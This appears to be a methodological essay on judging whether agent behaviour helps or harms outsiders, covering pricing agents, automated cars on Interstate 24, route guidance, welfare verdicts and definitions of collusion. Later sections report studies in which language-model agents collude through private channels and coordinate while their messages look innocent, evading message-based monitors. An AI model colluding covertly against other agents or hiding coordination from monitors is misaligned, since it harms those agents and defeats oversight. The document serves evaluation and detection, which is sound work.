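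These experiments are better at showing that softer competition can occur than at measuring the net effect of adoption. Every round, Lee gives each seller a table of all four firms' prices for up to the last 20 rounds. German petrol stations can see their rivals' prices in a similar way, but sellers in many other markets can't. Lee's prompt also gives a fixed production cost, and the market has no recessions or booms, so a seller cannot earn more by responding better to changes in demand. A laboratory test could include this benefit by changing demand without warning and comparing consumer surplus as well as profit. Such tests are becoming more urgent as deployment gets easier. For example, Bichler and colleagues cite a public blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude.

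### Automated cars on Interstate 24

Some people outside the system are easier to observe in traffic, because a camera records every passing car, whoever is driving it. In heavy traffic, small differences in speed can grow into waves of braking that travel backwards through the cars. An automated car can reduce these waves by driving more smoothly, which may help the drivers behind it.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an early test on a circular track 260 metres long. When 21 or 22 cars drove round it, a stop-and-go wave formed, and the researchers dampened it by controlling a single car. They had measuring equipment in every car, so they could observe the effect on every driver. But the track had a single lane and no entrances or exits, so the test didn't include overtaking or cars joining and leaving.

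A much larger test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that a research group called CIRCLES put about 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour for five days. Some of the cars' control programs were based on mathematical models and others on AI. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) reports that the researchers adapted the cars' cruise control to use estimates of the traffic ahead, and that the project aimed to improve the motorway's energy efficiency by at least 10 percent.

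Almost 300 cameras monitored the road as part of a system that records more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes the system's purpose as tracking every vehicle over several miles, which lets researchers measure the speed and braking of ordinary drivers around the automated cars. But the cameras don't record drivers who are waiting to enter the motorway beyond the monitored stretch, or who switch to another road.

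Cameras don't measure fuel either, so researchers calculate it from each car's movements with an energy model. A model that overstates fuel use by the same percentage in all conditions still gives the correct percentage saving, but an error that depends on how people drive can distort it. Suppose a car really uses 10 units of fuel in stop-and-go traffic and 9.5 in smooth traffic, a saving of 5 percent. If the model overstates only the first figure by 5 percent, the saving appears to be about 9.5 percent. The project checked its models against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place while instruments measure it.

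Testing several control programs over five mornings leaves few days for each, and one accident or rainy day can change traffic more than 100 automated cars do. Comparing drivers behind an automated car with drivers elsewhere on the same morning avoids some of this problem. However, drivers who dislike the larger gap ahead of the automated car may change lanes, and the calmer drivers who stay would bias the comparison. An apparent fuel saving behind the automated cars would not be a global improvement if drivers in other lanes used that much more fuel, or if everyone saved fuel only by arriving later. The evaluator therefore needs fuel use and travel time for all lanes.

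### Route guidance and the roads it fills

When route guidance improves traffic on one road, the outsiders may be on another. Suppose a navigation app directs 200 of the 2,000 drivers on a crowded motorway through a nearby town.

| Group | Drivers | Change per driver | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users sent through the town | 200 | Save 5 minutes | 1,000 minutes saved |
| Drivers who stay on the motorway | 1,800 | Save half a minute | 900 minutes saved |
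| Local drivers in the town | 400 | Lose 4 minutes | 1,600 minutes lost |

The total improves by 300 minutes. If local drivers lost 5 minutes each instead of 4, the total would worsen by 100 minutes, but the figures for the app's users and the motorway would not change, so measuring the motorway alone would show a gain in both cases. Even the full table leaves out residents, who get more noise and more dangerous streets.

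To measure this in a real town, the evaluator needs travel times on both roads and a period without guidance, such as an app outage. An outage is useful because its cause is usually unrelated to that day's traffic. The comparison would fail if a traffic jam caused the outage by overloading the app with users. The comparison also measures the effect only at the current number of users, and the effect may reverse as that number grows, as with Braess's shortcut.

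## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An evaluator who has measured how a behaviour affects insiders and outsiders still has to decide what to call it. Evaluators can easily claim too much, for example by calling the behaviour harmless to outsiders because a small trial found no significant loss.

### From measurements to a verdict

The table covers cases in which insiders gain, since that is usually what prompts the claim.

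| Measured pattern | Verdict | Evidence the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | Global improvement under the Pareto criterion, the sum, the minimum and the Nash product | An interval above zero for each group, and a check that group averages don't hide losers |
| The total rises, but some people lose | Global improvement under the sum, though other rules may reject it | An interval above zero for the total, and the size of each group's loss |
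| Insiders gain about as much as outsiders lose | Local improvement by transfer | An interval for the total that stays within a margin fixed beforehand |
| Insiders gain, and the total falls | Local improvement with a global loss | An interval below zero for the total |
| The total could have risen or fallen by an amount that matters | Undetermined | A statement of which measurement would settle the question |

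If the insiders lose, the evaluator can interpret the total the same way, but there is no local improvement. The sellers' price war in the opening example was a global improvement of this kind.

An estimated total near zero can mean a transfer or a lack of data. Suppose the evaluator decides beforehand that a change of less than 5 in the total is too small to matter. An estimate of 0 with an interval from −3 to 3 then supports a verdict of transfer. The same estimate with an interval from −30 to 30 supports no verdict, because the behaviour could be creating or destroying a lot of value.

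The interval should come from the total in each independent run, not from separate intervals for insiders and outsiders. Suppose insiders gain 10, 30 and 50 in three runs, and outsiders lose the same amount in each run, so the total is always 0. An evaluator who treats the two averages as independent would give that total a standard error of about 16 and call the result undetermined, even though the insiders' gains exactly match the outsiders' losses. When insiders and outsiders do well in the same runs, treating the averages as independent makes the total look more certain than it is.

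### Outsiders nobody measured

Evaluators usually don't measure every outsider, and leaving some out of the total amounts to assuming that they neither gained nor lost. If the welfare rule is the sum, the evaluator can instead calculate how large their combined loss would have to be to reverse the verdict.

Suppose insiders gain 40, measured outsiders lose 10, and the behaviour affects another 200 people whom nobody has measured. The measured net gain is 30. An average loss of 0.15 (30 / 200) among the unmeasured people would cancel it.

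One way to judge whether 0.15 is a large loss is to compare it with what the measured outsiders lost, which is 0.2 each if there are 50 of them. If the 200 unmeasured people also lost 0.2 each, their combined loss would be 40, and the total would fall by 10. The verdict therefore holds only if the unmeasured people lose less than three-quarters as much as the measured ones. That might be a safe assumption if they live far from the system, but not if the evaluator left them out only because they were hard to reach.

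A survey can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator questions a random 50 of the 200 and finds an average loss of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 percent interval for the average across all 200 extends from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.12, which is below the average loss of 0.15 that would cancel the measured gain of 30. If that gain is exact, the total has risen. But if the gain has its own interval of 10 to 50, the estimated total after subtracting the surveyed loss is 20, with an interval from about −5 to 45, and the verdict is undetermined again.

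An average can also hide a rare but severe loss. Three people who lose 10 each cancel the gain just as 200 people who lose 0.15 each do. A random survey of 50 would miss all three about 42 percent of the time and might then show no loss. If a behaviour could do serious harm to a few people, the evaluator needs to look for those people directly, for example in complaints or accident records.

### Weak and strong collusion

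In every row of the verdict table between the first and the last, some people gain while others lose. In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a general definition of collusion between learning agents that makes this idea precise. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it. Let π stand for all the agents' policies under the baseline and π′ for their policies under the new behaviour, and let Uᵏ be agent k's expected return, with later rewards discounted. The new policies are weakly collusive if there is a group C of at least two agents, and a separate group V of at least one, such that

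Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every agent j in C

Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every agent i in V

Collusion is strong if π and π′ are both also equilibria. Intent doesn't matter in either version, so sellers that reach high prices by trial and error can count as colluding.

Weak collusion doesn't imply a global loss. Option A in the discussion of welfare rules is weakly collusive, although it raises the sum from 40 to 52. The definition also doesn't require V to include everyone outside the group, so a change that benefits thousands of agents and harms one still counts as weakly collusive.

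In other cases the definition is too narrow. Only agents in the game can be victims, so the three-seller cartel has no victims unless the evaluator adds the customers as a player. The two-seller cartel that lost money once the third seller adapted isn't collusion under the definition either, although it cost customers 8.5.

The strong version also indicates whether the gain will last. The three-seller cartel is only weak collusion if the sellers meet once, but it can be strong collusion if they meet repeatedly.

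Both versions face objections when the agents are language models. Such an agent's preferences may change with the wording of the prompt, so there may be no fixed utility that describes them. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, leave rewards out of their model of a multi-agent system and classify each action as either self-interested or socially beneficial. This avoids assigning utilities, but someone still has to decide which actions benefit society, and that is often the question the evaluator is trying to answer.

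The objection matters less for the weak version, because an evaluator can use the profit or score that the agent's user receives, whatever the agent prefers. The strong version has the further problem that language-model agents need not play equilibria, as Zeng and Rudzicz point out. They test only for weak collusion.

### Shortfall from the best joint outcome

When agents have an agreed common goal, the evaluator can measure harm to that goal directly. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language-model agents that divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or route hospital patients. In the software setting, each agent claims one task. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed and falls with their cost and with duplicate claims.

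A coalition is collusive to degree Δ if its choices leave the team's score at least Δ below the best achievable:

F(x\*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

Here F is the team's score, x\* is the best combination of choices, and x is the combination that includes the coalition's choices. The best combination is often out of reach, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues compare the team's score with the coalition to its score in normal operation. Suppose the best score is 100, and the team normally scores 90 but scores 88 when two agents form a coalition. The team is then 12 points short of the best score, but only 2 of those points appeared with the coalition.

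This approach works without equilibria or a separate utility for each agent, but it needs a common goal that covers everyone affected, which rival sellers don't have. The shortfall also doesn't detect transfers, because it stays at zero if the coalition gains exactly what its teammates lose.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a measure called coalition advantage. For each agent, they calculate regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. In the hospital setting, they told some coalitions to favour themselves. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, it usually had an advantage over the other agents. The team's overall shortfall in these runs was 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in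 ordinary runs, so monitoring only the overall score would not have revealed the advantage.

An agent can have low regret and still do poorly, though. Suppose two coalition members claim tasks worth 10 each and leave a third agent with a task worth 4. If claiming a task that someone else has taken earns nothing, the third agent couldn't have done better given the others' choices. All three agents have zero regret and the coalition advantage is zero, even though each member earned more than twice as much as the third agent. The evaluator should also compare what each agent received with what it would have received under the baseline.

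### Judging by messages and judging by actions

Nakamura and colleagues tested how well agents' messages match their actions, since messages can seem like the most direct evidence of collusion. They gave two agents in a team a private channel, without telling them to collude, and ran 19 models on the same ten random seeds with and without the channel. Another language model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

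The private channel raised the average message rating by 0.51, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect any gain from the agents' actions. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues use the term colluding "on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then often choose ordinary actions.

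A poor judge probably doesn't explain the gap, since on 36 transcripts the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as another human rater did. But the private channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, so the effect may not come from secrecy alone.

Actions can also favour a coalition when its messages look innocent. Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of seeds for GPT-4.1 mini to 50 and found that the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) but the message rating by only 0.13 (interval −0.01 to 0.26). They chose this model because it had shown a large advantage in the first test, so the estimate may be too high. Rose and colleagues found a clearer case in a test where agents colluded without being instructed to and mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

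The evaluator should therefore judge welfare by outcomes. Messages can be used to decide where to look for harm and to help explain a loss already found.

### A reporting checklist, applied to one claim

Zeng and Rudzicz report outcomes for both sides when two of four language-model players form an alliance against the others. They use two games: a card game in which players bluff and challenge one another, and a text version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. The table gives the average score per player and game before and after the alliance formed. It also gives the scores of the same pairs of models over the same stretches of play in runs without an alliance.

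| | Members, before | Members, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, alliance | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Card game, no alliance | 8.36 | 8.65 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Clean Up, alliance | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Clean Up, no alliance | 6.33 | 5.96 | 5.33 | 5.84 |

They conclude that the alliances meet the definition of weak collusion in both games. The next table lists what any report of a local or global improvement should contain, with each item applied to the claim about the card game.

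| Item | What to report | The card-game claim |
|---|---|---|
| Affected set | Who counts, and whom the evaluator left out | The four players, which is everyone in this game |
| Baseline | The alternative, and whether it ran under the same conditions | Runs without an alliance, in which the others already scored higher before the alliance formed |
| Welfare rule | The formula, its units and its zero | Each player's own score, with no rule for the total |
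| Adoption shares | The shares tested, and the share expected in use | Two of four players |
| Independent runs | The number of runs, and what varied between them | Three sequences of 50 games, with the same two models as members |
| Outsider outcomes | The average change for each group, with an interval | A rise of 0.06, with no interval |
| Conditions that reverse the verdict | The smallest changes in assumptions that would alter it | Scoring players relative to their rivals |

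The baseline item matters most here. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the others lost by comparing the others' 3.06 points after the alliance formed with 3.89 in the runs without one. But the others were already behind before the alliance formed, with 2.99 points against 3.90, so their score did not fall from its earlier level. The members' large gain is well supported, but whether the others lost is undetermined. The effect sizes in the paper imply that the others' scores vary by about 5 points from game to game. Even if all the games were independent, the interval for the change in their score would extend more than a point in either direction, so they could have lost over a third of it. Zeng and Rudzicz call their significance tests exploratory because games in the same sequence share a history.

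In Clean Up, the local gain is the uncertain part. The players outside the alliance lost nearly everything, and the four players' combined score fell by half, from about 25 to 12. But the alliance's members didn't detectably gain. They averaged 5.87 after it formed, slightly less than the 5.96 in the runs without one. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that the members' cumulative score was higher than the same pair's without an alliance, but given these averages, that lead must come from the games before the alliance formed. The result is a clear global loss with no demonstrated local gain, so it doesn't establish weak collusion either. A second kind of alliance left the same gaps in the evidence in both games.

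Judged by the sum of scores, the card-game alliance even looks like a global improvement, since the four players' combined score rises from about 27 to 70. That verdict depends on treating points as valuable in themselves. If a prize goes to the highest scorer, the lead matters instead, and the members' average lead grew from about 7 points to 29. The other players would then be clearly worse off even with the same score as before, because the alliance would have made the prize harder for them to win without making it larger.
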